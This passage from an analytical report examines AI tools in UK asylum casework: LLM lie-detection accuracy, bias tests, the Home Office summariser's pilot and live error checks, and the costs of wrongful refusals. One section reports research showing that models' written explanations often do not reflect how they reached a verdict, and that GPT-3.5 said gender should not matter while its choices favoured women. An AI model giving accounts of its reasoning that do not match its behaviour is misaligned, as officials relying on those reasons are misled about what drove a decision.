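Some models have done much better. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. With one prompt, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, correctly classified 74% of the true reviews and 75% of the fake ones. With a more neutral question, it caught only 59% of the fakes. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, judged 93% of the reviews to be true with the prompt that worked best for o3.

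Researchers can also train a program specifically on labelled lies and truths. According to Markowitz and Levine, such programs sometimes do better than people, but rarely by enough for researchers to abandon human judgment. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best trained model reached 64% on accounts that mixed true and false parts. A model trained on other deception data reached only 56%, and it identified 35% of the deceptive accounts.

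False asylum claims may often mix true and invented details. An applicant who invents an arrest can still describe a real home town, party and journey.

The usefulness of a "deceptive" verdict depends on how many honest people also receive it. Without the retrieved passages, the models in Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study detected 43.8% of lies and wrongly labelled 37.9% of honest people as deceptive. If 300 of 1,000 applicants had invented an important part of their story, models with those rates would flag 131 liars and 265 honest applicants. An official who thought an applicant had a 30% chance of lying should raise that estimate to only 33% after seeing the flag.

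At o3's best rates on hotel reviews, the model would flag 225 liars and 182 honest applicants. A flag should therefore raise the official's estimate of the chance that an applicant is lying to 55%, but 45% of the people flagged would still be honest.

People may rely on a flag more than these numbers justify. They are usually reluctant to accuse others of lying. But in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, by Köbis, von Schenk and colleagues, the minority of participants who chose to see an algorithm's prediction consistently relied on it to make accusations.

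The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than those tested here and may do better, especially where they can notice a contradiction or check a claim against reports. Greater capability would help less if the text of a statement contains no reliable trace of a lie. Opinions about friends appear to contain none, since none of the four models did much better than chance on them under any theory.

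### Language, origin and religion

A judgment of truthfulness should not depend on whether the applicant speaks good English. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, ran a related test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They generated 10,000 pairs of fictional immigrants and had each model act as a US immigration officer and choose one from each pair. The profiles varied in nine respects, including language skills, origin and job plans. Mao and Zhao compared the models' choices with those made by Americans in an earlier experiment.

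Their statistical model gives each characteristic a coefficient, a number that is positive if the characteristic makes someone more likely to be chosen and negative if it makes them less likely. The coefficients for language are much larger for the GPT models than for people, but so are most of the others, because the models followed their preferences more predictably. Comparing each language penalty with the advantage of having a job contract shows its relative importance:

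| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken English, compared with fluent | −0.33 | −2.34 | −1.87 |
| Interpreter, compared with fluent English | −0.84 | −2.01 | −1.96 |
| Job contract, compared with plans to look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Broken English penalty ÷ contract advantage | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Interpreter penalty ÷ contract advantage | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Relative to a job contract, people penalised the use of an interpreter more than either model did. GPT-3.5 penalised broken English more than people did, and GPT-4 penalised it slightly less.

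The raw coefficients still matter when two applicants are otherwise identical. The statistical model gives the chance of choosing the one who used an interpreter over the one who spoke fluent English as:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.84) = 30%

for people, and about 12% for both GPT models. A model that follows a mild preference very consistently can exclude more applicants than people who share the preference but often make exceptions.

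The comparison has other limits. People answering the original question said whom they would personally prefer to admit, while the models had to act as officials. Both GPT models are now old. Most importantly, the task concerned general immigration, where an official might reasonably consider English relevant to finding work. It did not involve judging whether anyone was telling the truth.

The nationality results were more favourable to the models. People penalised applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, but the GPT models did not, and GPT-4 slightly favoured Iraqis. But GPT-4 almost always rejected people who had once entered the country without permission. This would be a serious problem in a tool for refugees, because many of them have no legal way to travel.

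Evidence on religion is thinner. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) cite a 2021 study in which GPT-3 continued the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" with violence about two-thirds of the time. They also designed a test in which a model summarises two refugee case files that are identical except for one phrase. The phrase identifies the applicant as Muslim in one file and as Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular in the other. The paper states that its numerical results are placeholders, so the gaps it reports, of 14 to 27 percentage points and all to the disadvantage of Muslims, are not evidence of bias in any model.

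The design is useful, with two adjustments. Its main measure is the average size of the difference within each pair, regardless of which version does worse. Even an unbiased model would show such a difference if its answers varied at random, so the direction of the difference is more informative, and Mohammad and Sheikh plan to report that too. Changing the religion in a refugee claim can also change the real danger, since a convert to Christianity may face persecution where a Muslim would not. To test credibility alone, researchers would have to ask the model only whether an account of a past event is credible, using an event that could have happened to either applicant.

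### Why a written reason is not proof

A model can generate a fluent, professional explanation of its verdict, such as that Daniel, the invented schoolteacher, "gave only a vague description of the cell". An official reading this could reasonably assume that a fuller description would have changed the verdict.

But the model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing what is already there. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the model has already written "deceptive" when it begins the explanation, and the most likely continuation is a good argument for that verdict. Had the verdict been "truthful", the model could have praised Daniel for not inventing details about a room he barely saw. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the verdict, but it may still leave out other things that influenced it. As Mohammad and Sheikh note, Turpin and colleagues showed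 in 2023 that step-by-step explanations frequently do not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Mao and Zhao found this gap in GPT-3.5. When they interviewed the model, it responded that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but its 10,000 choices favoured women, and more strongly than people did.

The style of a model's explanation is no better a guide to its accuracy. Markowitz and Levine measured how formal and analytical the models' written reasons were. Prompts based on interpersonal deception theory produced some of the most formal reasons but had the lowest accuracy of the seven theories, 50.9%. Prompts based on the theory with the highest accuracy produced some of the most informal reasons.

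A better check is to change one thing in the transcript and run the model again. If adding detail to Daniel's description of the cell leaves the verdict the same, vagueness was not decisive. If correcting his grammar changes the verdict, his grammar influenced the model, regardless of the explanation it gave.

### The case for a more even judge

Officials' written reasons can also leave out what really persuaded them, and nobody can make an official forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. A model can be tested this way thousands of times, which is a good reason to take the idea of an automated judge seriously.

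An applicant's chances depend heavily on who decides the case, and Hertz and colleagues link part of this problem to officials' assumptions about memory and behaviour. One model with one fixed prompt would give the same file the same answer whoever was on duty. Its developer could also write the research into the prompt, for example by instructing the model to ignore small differences in dates, to expect new details in a second interview, and not to count a rape survivor's initial silence against her. Authorities can train officials to do the same, but checking whether they do so in every case is much harder.

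On this view, the model only needs to be less arbitrary than officials and no worse than they are at detecting lies, which they probably don't do well.

However, a model that treats identical files identically may still treat similar applicants differently. Rewording a prompt can change a model's labels, and rewording the testimony might do so too. Two applicants with the same history could then get different verdicts because their interpreters have different styles. A perfectly consistent model can also be wrong. One that labelled every account with a discrepancy untruthful would have rejected all 39 refugees in the 2002 study.

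Stoyanova (2026) points out that new technology may move discretion from individual asylum officers to the people who design the system. In Markowitz and Levine's results, the share of statements that models labelled truthful ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory in the prompt, which gives an idea of how much discretion the designers could have. An unusually strict prompt would affect every applicant the system assesses, not just those interviewed by one strict officer.

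Researchers could test whether a model is more even-handed than officials by giving both the same transcripts in several versions. Some versions would differ only in things that should not matter, such as the interpreter's style or the applicant's fluency. Others would contain a real contradiction about a central event. A good judge would respond only to the contradiction.

Measuring accuracy requires a separate experiment in which the researchers know who is lying. Recognised refugees with no reason to lie, like those Herlihy and colleagues interviewed, could give accounts that are very probably true. They would tell them twice through an interpreter, with a long delay between interviews. Volunteers from the same countries could add an invented arrest to an otherwise true life story. The officials and the model would then judge all the interviews, and the researchers would score their judgements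 of true and false accounts separately. Volunteers have much less at stake than asylum seekers and less reason to rehearse, so their false accounts might be easier to spot than those in real claims.

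## AI summaries of asylum interviews

A summary can affect whether an official believes an applicant even if it contains no opinion about them. Officials compare what an applicant said on different occasions, so a summary that misreports one statement can make a consistent account look contradictory. The UK Home Office rolled out its Asylum Case Summarisation tool to caseworkers nationally in April 2026.

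### How a summary can create a contradiction

Suppose that Daniel, the invented schoolteacher, answers the same questions in writing and at his interview, and that a model then summarises the interview:

| | Questionnaire | Interview | AI summary of the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | "Police arrested me on 4 March." | "They came to the school around 10 February, but that day they only asked questions. They took me away on 4 March." | Police came to his school around 10 February, questioned him and took him away. |
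| Names | "I gave them my cousin's name." | "I gave them no names, apart from my cousin's. He was already abroad." | He gave the police no names. |

Daniel's two accounts agree. The summary conflicts with his questionnaire twice, because the model merged two visits into one and dropped the words "apart from my cousin's".

An official who works from the summary could write in good faith that Daniel changed the date he gave for his arrest and denied at interview that he had named anyone. That would be a negative credibility finding on two central facts. Because of it, Daniel could also lose the benefit of the doubt for the nine days in a cell that he cannot document.

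Errors like these are easy to make when a model compresses 50 pages into a short document, because a sentence usually reads just as well without the words that express doubt, an exception or a gap in time. A model also tends to write what usually comes next in similar texts, and "the police came and took him away" is a more common story than a visit followed by an arrest three weeks later. Summaries can also miss corrections. Daniel might give a wrong date early in the interview and correct it an hour later, and the summary might keep only the wrong one. If his lawyer sends corrections in a separate letter, a summary made from the transcript alone will not contain them.

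The same process can help an applicant who is lying. If Daniel had really given two different dates for his arrest, a summary might keep only one, and the official would never see the contradiction.

Summaries can also weaken an account without getting anything wrong, because they remove detail, which officials treat as a sign of truthfulness. For example, an applicant may spend ten minutes describing the cell where he was held, and the summary may record only that he described it.

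Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officers summarise a case partly to order their own thinking before they decide, and that they lose this benefit when AI writes the summary. This is plausible, since an officer who has to put Daniel's two police visits in sequence will notice that there were two. But the argument comes from a campaign against the tools, and the British pilot did not test it.

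### The 2024 pilot

Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* notes that the Home Office developed its summariser with the company Methods Analytics. The department tried the tool in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. The trial had two eight-week phases, one in May to June 2024 and the other in September to October. In the first phase, 60 officials used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

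Officials with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 72 minutes per case without the tool and 49 with it. The officials recorded their own times. The Home Office does not report that it assigned people to the groups at random or that the groups had similar cases. The comparison group had only 15 people, so a few slow readers could account for part of the gap.

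Technical specialists, the staff who check caseworkers' decisions, read every summary before anyone used it. They removed 9%, which would be about 30 summaries, for being inaccurate or incomplete. The officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's other results therefore cover only the summaries that passed this check.

The users' opinions come from a survey that only 26 people answered after the first phase. The Home Office discarded the second survey because it had just six responses. The published percentages fit whole numbers of people out of 26:

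| Opinion | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would continue to use the tool | 65% | 17 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the information | 23% | 6 |

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said in interviews that they saved little time because the references were missing. Presumably they had to search the transcript for each passage they wanted. A reference after "He gave the police no names" would have let an official find the omitted detail about the cousin in seconds.

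### Whether the pilot could have detected harm

The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers had checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. None of their reasons for faulting a decision related to the tool.

The pilot was too small to give much confidence in its results. The Home Office did not publish the size of the sample or the proportions. It recorded the results in Calibre, its quality-assurance system, and *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), found problems with those records. For the year to October 2025, the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory. The inspectors calculated 54%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

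In the year to March 2025, which includes the pilot, the inspectors rated 51% of decisions satisfactory. If the pilot's rate was also about half, the two groups could easily have differed by up to 11 percentage points by chance, even if reviewers had checked all 334 and 95 cases, and by more if they had checked fewer. The tool could therefore have made decisions noticeably better or worse without the pilot showing it.

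A reviewer would also have had to trace a mistake back to the summary. If an official refused Daniel asylum for changing the date of his arrest, a reviewer who read only the decision would see an ordinary inconsistency in his account.

The 9% error rate is also approximate. Technical specialists produced it, and when senior caseworkers checked the specialists' work on decisions in the year to March 2025, they found only 28% of it satisfactory. Checking a summary against a transcript is a different and perhaps easier task, but the specialists probably missed some errors.

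The Home Office compared case outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference between the groups, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test this for all characteristics. A tool could therefore have passed the pilot even if it worked well on interviews with Afghans but badly on interviews with Eritreans.

Eleven users also gave interviews, and none thought the summaries had influenced or could influence their decisions, since the tool does not replace any stage of the process. But an official can follow every required stage and still start reading the transcript with a mistaken idea of its contents.

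The research note sensibly recommended that the Home Office fix the known limitations before a full rollout, monitor the tool continuously in the early stages, and carry out a full evaluation afterwards.

### The 203 checked summaries

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. In an answer to Parliament published the next day, Norris wrote that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out".

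The results of the first live checks became public through a freedom-of-information response, FOI2026/10371, on WhatDoTheyKnow, a website for making such requests publicly. Illingworth (2026) quotes from it in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The published account does not explain the other 19.

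Summaries that failed or that someone flagged went to a second review. It covered 56 summaries and failed 30 of them. If all 45 failures went forward, 11 more must have been flagged. Those 11 could be among the missing 19, but that would still leave 8 unexplained. The failure rate depends on how one treats these gaps:

| Way of counting | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 failures at the second review, out of 203 | 15% |
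| 45 failures at the first check, out of 203 | 22% |
| 45 failures, out of the 184 with a known result | 24% |
| 45 failures plus the 19 unexplained, out of 203 | 32% |

According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), Open Rights Group's full report gives the 22% and 15% figures and calls both "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but it does not show that the tool got worse, because the Home Office used different tests in the two periods. In the live checks, a summary could fail for not being useful even if everything in it was true, which would push the rate up. Missing information was enough for removal in the pilot but is not in the live checks, which would push the rate down.

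Whichever figure is right, officials now receive the bad summaries, which is an important change from the pilot. Specialists check a sample of the summaries, so Open Rights Group goes too far in writing that there is no quality assurance for them. But nobody screens every summary before an official opens it.

### Whether a missing fact can fail a summary

Illingworth also quotes the Home Office's explanation of the marking. The form has five criteria, and a summary fails if the specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview.

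Specialists score relevance as a separate criterion, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A low relevance score does not fail the summary.

An omission can still matter indirectly. If a summary of Daniel's interview left out the arrest, a specialist would probably judge it useless for orientation. The danger is that a summary could give a good general picture but lack one decisive fact. It could describe the party, the arrest and the journey correctly but leave out Daniel's statement that an officer threatened to kill him if he came back. Such a summary could pass because it would be consistent with the transcript and useful for orientation.

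Daniel's two errors are harder to score. Merging the police visits is a factual mistake, but a specialist might not lower the consistency score to 2 for one wrong date in an otherwise accurate page. Omitting the cousin makes the remaining sentence false, so one specialist might count the error under relevance and another under consistency. The marking form would show how specialists should treat such cases, but the Home Office has not published it.

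### How much of the output the checks cover

According to Open Rights Group, specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Illingworth explains that they checked 203 summaries, while an average of 17,515 cases pass through the Home Office each month, or about 70,000 over the four months.

The true share is probably higher. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and the cases handled did not necessarily all include a newly summarised interview. Tuckett reports that only about 58,500 cases were waiting for a first decision in October 2025, and fewer than 50,000 a month later, so 70,000 summaries by the following July would be surprising. The tool was also live for only about three months of that period. If it produced 20,000 summaries, specialists checked 1% of them.

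This makes the sample look less negligible, but how specialists picked the 203 matters more than the percentage. The failure rate is a fair estimate for all summaries if they picked at random, but too high if they picked cases that looked doubtful.

Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The actual number of bad summaries must be far higher, because at a 15% failure rate even 20,000 summaries would include 3,000 that were unfit for use. Caseworkers either rarely notice the errors or rarely report them.

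### Reading everything, 23 minutes faster

The Home Office responds to criticism mainly by pointing to its rule that officials decide the claims and must read all the evidence themselves. Its regular quality checks include a question on whether the official considered all the supporting documents submitted. However, Illingworth reports that these checks do not cover the AI summary, and a second minister, Anna Turley, confirmed this in August.

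Ministers also promote the tool as a way to save time. In March 2026, Norris told Parliament that officials using it had reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster. The Home Office measured this saving in the time spent reviewing transcripts, which officials are supposed to read in full. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

That is likely but not certain. Someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. Officials may also read a transcript more than once, and the Home Office presents the tool partly as a way for them to refamiliarise themselves with a case. In Tuckett's survey of 252 decision-makers, 73% said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews an applicant also decides the claim. An official who had interviewed Daniel would already have heard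 him mention his cousin, and might use the summary only to avoid rereading the transcript weeks later.

But this gives little protection when a case changes hands, which must happen often. Tuckett found that 42% of decision-makers left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the role. A colleague who takes over Daniel's file has never met him and may read the summary before any other version of his story.

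Officials are also under pressure to read less. In the same survey, 84% of decision-makers thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% thought they prioritised its quality. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, although no core unit was meeting its quality target. For an official who is behind on targets, the obvious way to save time with a summary is to skim the transcript. The pilot's logs do not show whether anyone did this. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages of a transcript officials open and for how long.

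The tool has not visibly made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. This does not show that the summaries slowed decisions, because high staff turnover or a smaller backlog could explain the drop in numbers. A saving of 23 minutes is also trivial compared with the weeks or months between interview and decision.

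### The policy-search tool

Asylum Policy Search, the Home Office's tool for country information, doesn't process the applicant's testimony, but it can affect how credible that testimony seems. If the tool left out a line about arrests of teachers in Daniel's region, his own arrest would seem less likely.

The Home Office tested the tool in two other units from October to December 2024. The 50 officials who used it logged 270 cases, and the 30 who worked without it logged 214. The users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the answer had enough information and references for 82% of queries. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately, but only 54% would continue to use it.

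Its errors are easier to catch than the summariser's, because it gives references and officials are supposed to open the full country note. The notes are also the Home Office's own documents, so its country specialists can check an answer without reading a claimant's file. But a mistake about a country could recur in every claim from that country.

In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing the search tool. Turley confirmed in a letter, reported by Electronic Immigration Network, that the testing had stopped by August. The tool remains in use, and Open Rights Group found no ongoing checks on the text it generates.

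### What the borders inspector found

Tuckett's report is the nearest thing to an independent inspection of these tools, but it hardly covers the summariser. The inspectors finished their work in December 2025, before the summariser was in general use, and only six of the decision-makers they surveyed had tried it. Parliament received the report in June 2026, after national use had begun.

The report devotes one paragraph to AI. It describes the use of AI in asylum casework as "in its infancy" and notes that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. It also reports that staff had used general-purpose chatbots such as Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these incidents.

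Of the 252 decision-makers in the survey, 95 had used the search tool and 38 had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions. Some of those 38 may have used them harmlessly, for example to correct grammar. Still, banning the official summariser would not by itself keep AI summaries out of asylum files, because an official could paste a transcript into a chatbot. There would then be no sample of checked summaries.

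Of the 138 people who gave an opinion, 72 agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. Only 110 people had said they had used any AI tool, so at least 28 of these opinions came from people who said they had not.

None of Tuckett's three recommendations concerns AI. Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office to request an inspection of the two tools, but nobody had carried one out as of October 2026.

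### What the Home Office has disclosed

The Home Office published the pilot evaluation voluntarily. Most of what is known about live use became public because two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, tabled eleven written questions and campaigners filed freedom-of-information requests. Illingworth counts ten requests, five of which the Home Office refused because answering would cost too much.

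The Home Office also refused to release more information about how it had evaluated the pilots. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the refusal was lawful because the information related to the making of government policy and others had supplied some of it in confidence. The ruling does not show that the evaluation was sound.

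The prompts for the summariser are still secret. They matter because an instruction to "list the key events" could produce a very different summary from an instruction to "keep every expression of doubt". In April 2026 the minister Mike Tapp would not say whether the department would publish its data protection impact assessments, which set out how a system might harm the people whose data it uses. Campaigners have since obtained redacted copies.

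The two tools are missing from the government's register of algorithms, which does list summarising tools from the schools inspectorate, the prosecution service and the courts. The Home Office says that development began before registration became mandatory, and that it is completing the records retrospectively. It also plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". An audit's results may well change as the tools develop, but errors are most likely in new tools, and officials are already using these on real claims.

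Turley wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told" that officials have used AI on their claim. A legal opinion for Open Rights Group criticises this practice, among others. An applicant can correct the record of the interview but does not see the summary. Daniel is the only person who would know, without rereading the transcript, that the police came twice and that he had named his cousin.

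## What each kind of error costs

A judgment is wrongly negative if it treats a truthful account as untruthful, and wrongly positive if it does the reverse. If an official disbelieves Daniel, the invented schoolteacher, because a summary left out his cousin, Daniel is harmed. If an official believes a false account because a summary hides a real contradiction, the harm falls on other people, mostly in small shares. An error rate counts each of these as one mistake.

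### Who bears each error

If an official disbelieves a truthful applicant, the applicant will usually lose the claim. The state may then detain them and send them back to the people they fled. Applicants can normally stay while they appeal, but asylum appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

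If the official believes an untruthful applicant, someone who may not need protection gets it. In the UK, protection brings permission to stay, the right to work, and access to mainstream housing and benefits. The public pays for this, and people who hear of such cases may lose trust in the asylum system. Truthful applicants can also suffer if officials become more suspicious of similar stories.

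A state can partly correct a wrong grant later. According to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026), the UK now gives most recognised refugees who claimed asylum on or after 2 March 2026 only 30 months' permission to stay, then reviews their status. A later review can't correct a wrong refusal if the police have killed the person after their return.

States rarely track the applicants they return, so little is known about how often these people come to harm. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, point out that even when someone has come to harm, it is hard to establish whether the reason was one that the Refugee Convention covers. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026) reports almost 90,000 returns since July 2024, including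 some of people who were not asylum seekers, but does not cover what happened to anyone after their return.

Individual cases become known when a relative, a journalist or an aid organisation investigates. They can prove that returned people come to harm, but they can't be used to calculate how often this happens. Suppose researchers tried to follow 100 returned applicants and found 60, of whom 6 had suffered persecution. The figure for the whole group could be from 6% to 46%, depending on what happened to the 40 they could not find. The missing people may have fared worse than the others, since someone in prison or in hiding is harder to reach.

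### When to refuse under uncertainty

An official who is unsure about a claim has to risk one error or the other. Decision theory gives a rule for choosing between them.

Let p be the probability that the claim is sound, meaning that the applicant really meets the legal test. Wrongly granting a claim costs 1 unit, wrongly refusing one costs k units, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the official refuses, they are wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × k. If they grant, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Refusing is the cheaper choice when:

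p × k < 1 − p

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + k) < 1, and therefore:

p < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

| A wrong refusal costs | Refuse only if the chance that the claim is sound is below |
|---|---|
| the same as a wrong grant (k = 1) | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

With k = 9, the official should grant any claim with more than a 10% chance of being sound, even though many such claims are probably unsound. Suppose 100 claims each have a 10% chance. Granting them all produces about 90 wrong grants, which at one unit of harm each total 90 units. Refusing them all produces about 10 wrong refusals, which at nine units each also total 90. If the chance is higher, there are fewer wrong grants and more wrong refusals, so granting does less harm.

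The value of k, the harm of a wrongful refusal divided by the harm of a wrongful grant, is a moral judgment, but it can be broken down. Take a refugee who has a one-in-ten chance of persecution if the state returns them. Leaving aside detention and delay, the average harm of wrongly refusing such people is a tenth of the harm of the persecution itself. For k to be 9, being tortured or killed would have to be 90 times as bad as wrongly granting one person status. Many people would accept that ratio, and k would be higher for refugees in greater danger.

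Every standard of proof also implies a value of k. The balance of probabilities is a 50% threshold, which corresponds to k = 1. The UK's 2022 Act requires this standard for the first stage of a decision, which implies that disbelieving a truthful applicant at that stage is no worse than believing an untruthful one. The grant rate at initial decision fell from 77% in 2022 to 48% in the year to June 2025. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) attributes this largely to the higher standard. The Home Office's statisticians say that the mix of nationalities and conditions in their countries can also change the rate.

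### A 10% chance of what?

The 10% threshold at k = 9 measures something different from the one-in-ten chance in the US Supreme Court's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), although the figures are the same. The case concerned a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been imprisoned and tortured for his politics. The Court held that she did not have to show that persecution was more likely than not.

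The legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen imagined a country where every tenth adult man is killed or sent to a remote labour camp. He argued that any man who escapes from there has a well-founded fear of going back. The example takes it as given that the man comes from that country, so the 10% is the danger he faces if his account is true, not the chance that it is true.

Now suppose that an official thinks there is only a 30% chance that the man really comes from there. The answer depends on where the official applies the threshold:

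- With k = 9, the official grants the claim. It is sound if he comes from that country, so p is 30%, well above 10%.
- On the balance of probabilities, the official refuses, because his claimed origin is probably false.
- If the official multiplies the two chances and asks for an overall danger of 10%, the result is also a refusal, since 30% of 10% is only 3%.

The case neither supports nor rules out setting a credibility tool's threshold at 10%, because the Court did not decide how sure an official must be that a story is true.

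### Why the more accurate tool can do more harm

Suppose two tools judge the same 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are truthful and 400 are not. For simplicity, assume officials accept each tool's judgments and decide claims on truthfulness alone.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful applicants wrongly disbelieved | 36 | 12 |
| Untruthful applicants wrongly believed | 40 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 86.8% |
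| Cost at k = 1 | 76 | 132 |
| Cost at k = 10 | 400 | 240 |

Tool A makes far fewer mistakes than Tool B, but at k = 10 its mistakes do two-thirds more harm in total. With B instead of A, 24 fewer truthful applicants are judged untruthful, and 80 more untruthful applicants are judged truthful. The two tools do equal harm when 24 × k = 80, which gives a k of about 3.3. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrong grant, even though it is less accurate.

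The two tools could be one program with two settings. If the program scores each account, whoever sets the cut-off decides how many truthful applicants to risk disbelieving to catch one more liar. Setting the cut-off is a policy decision, even if it appears only as a number in a settings file.

The choice also depends on how many applicants are truthful. If only 300 of the 1,000 are, and the error rates stay the same, tool A wrongly disbelieves 18 and wrongly believes 70, while B wrongly disbelieves 6 and wrongly believes 210. At k = 10, A's weighted errors total 250 and B's total 270, so A becomes the better tool even though k hasn't changed. This makes the choice difficult, because no authority knows what share of applicants are truthful or can work it out from grant rates.

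Some untruthful applicants still have a sound claim. Suppose that, of the 80 additional untruthful applicants whom B believes, 8 would face persecution. Switching to B then protects 32 more people and produces 72 more wrong grants, and the ranking changes at a k of only 2.25. The opposite correction applies to truthful applicants who would be safe at home, because the state could refuse them even if it believed them.

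### The argument for erring towards protection

Hilary Evans Cameron, a Canadian legal scholar who represented refugee claimants for a decade, has made the fullest case for treating wrong refusals as the worse error. She set it out in her book, *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis* (2018), and summarised it in a lecture, *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments* (2019).

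She starts by claiming that no legal decision-maker can be neutral about doubt. The law must settle how certain an official has to be, what happens if they can't decide, and what they should assume at the outset. Each answer makes one of the two errors more common. Criminal courts openly favour the accused, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. The Refugee Convention leaves these choices to individual states.

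Evans Cameron finds an answer in two rules of refugee law. States must not return refugees to danger, and recognition only declares a status that refugees already have. An innocent person who is convicted is legally guilty until someone overturns the verdict, but a refugee who is wrongly refused is still a refugee, so a state that sends the person back breaks its promise without knowing it.

No state can promise never to make a mistake in an asylum case. One way to give the ban on returning refugees to danger a practical meaning is to read it as an instruction about how to design decisions. The rules must favour one kind of error or the other, and on this reading they should favour wrongly granting protection over wrongly refusing it.

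Evans Cameron's argument is weaker under American law because it depends on the ban on return protecting everyone who meets the refugee definition. In Cardoza-Fonseca, the US Supreme Court held that the ban covers only people whose life or freedom "would be threatened", which US law takes to mean more likely than not. A refugee with a 10% risk can receive asylum at the government's discretion, but sending that person home does not necessarily break the ban.

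She proposes that officials presume claimants are telling the truth and accept their evidence unless convinced that they are lying. Among the hundreds of Canadian refusals she studied, about 85% included a negative credibility judgment, and in about 75% of those, credibility was the only issue in dispute. Credibility alone therefore decided roughly 64% of the refusals. Just under two-thirds of the negative judgments relied partly on how the claimant had responded to danger, for example by leaving too late. She argues that people often push a familiar danger to the back of their minds, as drivers do with the risk of a crash.

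A presumption of truthfulness would let some false accounts through, because officials could rarely be sure that someone was lying. Evans Cameron accepts this. In the lecture she avoided fixing a ratio, because arguments about Blackstone's ten-to-one had become a distraction, and proposed instead that wrongly accepting a claim is "much better" than wrongly rejecting one. The Eyeopener, a student newspaper in Toronto, quotes a ten-to-one version from her book. A judge can apply "much better" as it stands, but a program with a cut-off needs a number. The phrase could fit a k of 3, which gives a threshold of 25%, or a k of 99, which gives 1%.

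Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) propose an AI tool that would show officials how uncertain a prediction about a claim is, and so make them less confident in their refusals. But the three expect such a tool to hurt claimants under current rules, because claimants bear the burden of proof and lose when the official is in doubt.

In one example, a woman's ex-husband wants to kill her and will be able to find her. The remaining question is whether the police would protect her, and there is very little evidence either way. Under current Canadian law, she has to prove that they wouldn't, so she loses. Under Evans Cameron's model, the official would compare her theory with the best opposing one and refuse only if the opposing theory were clearly more persuasive. If both were equally uncertain, she would win. The effect of displaying uncertainty could therefore depend on which rule applies.

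The proposal predates current chatbots and assumes a statistical tool that measures its own uncertainty well. The confidence figures that language models produce are often unreliable, so they could mislead an official about how much doubt there is.

### The argument from fraud and public trust

Governments usually argue the opposing case in terms of control. In its November 2026 article, the Home Office describes a system in which criminal gangs decided who entered the country, and people with no right to stay had little reason to expect removal. It lists the lower grant rate among its results and supports a bill to replace the appeals tribunal and end "the merry-go-round of repeated appeals".

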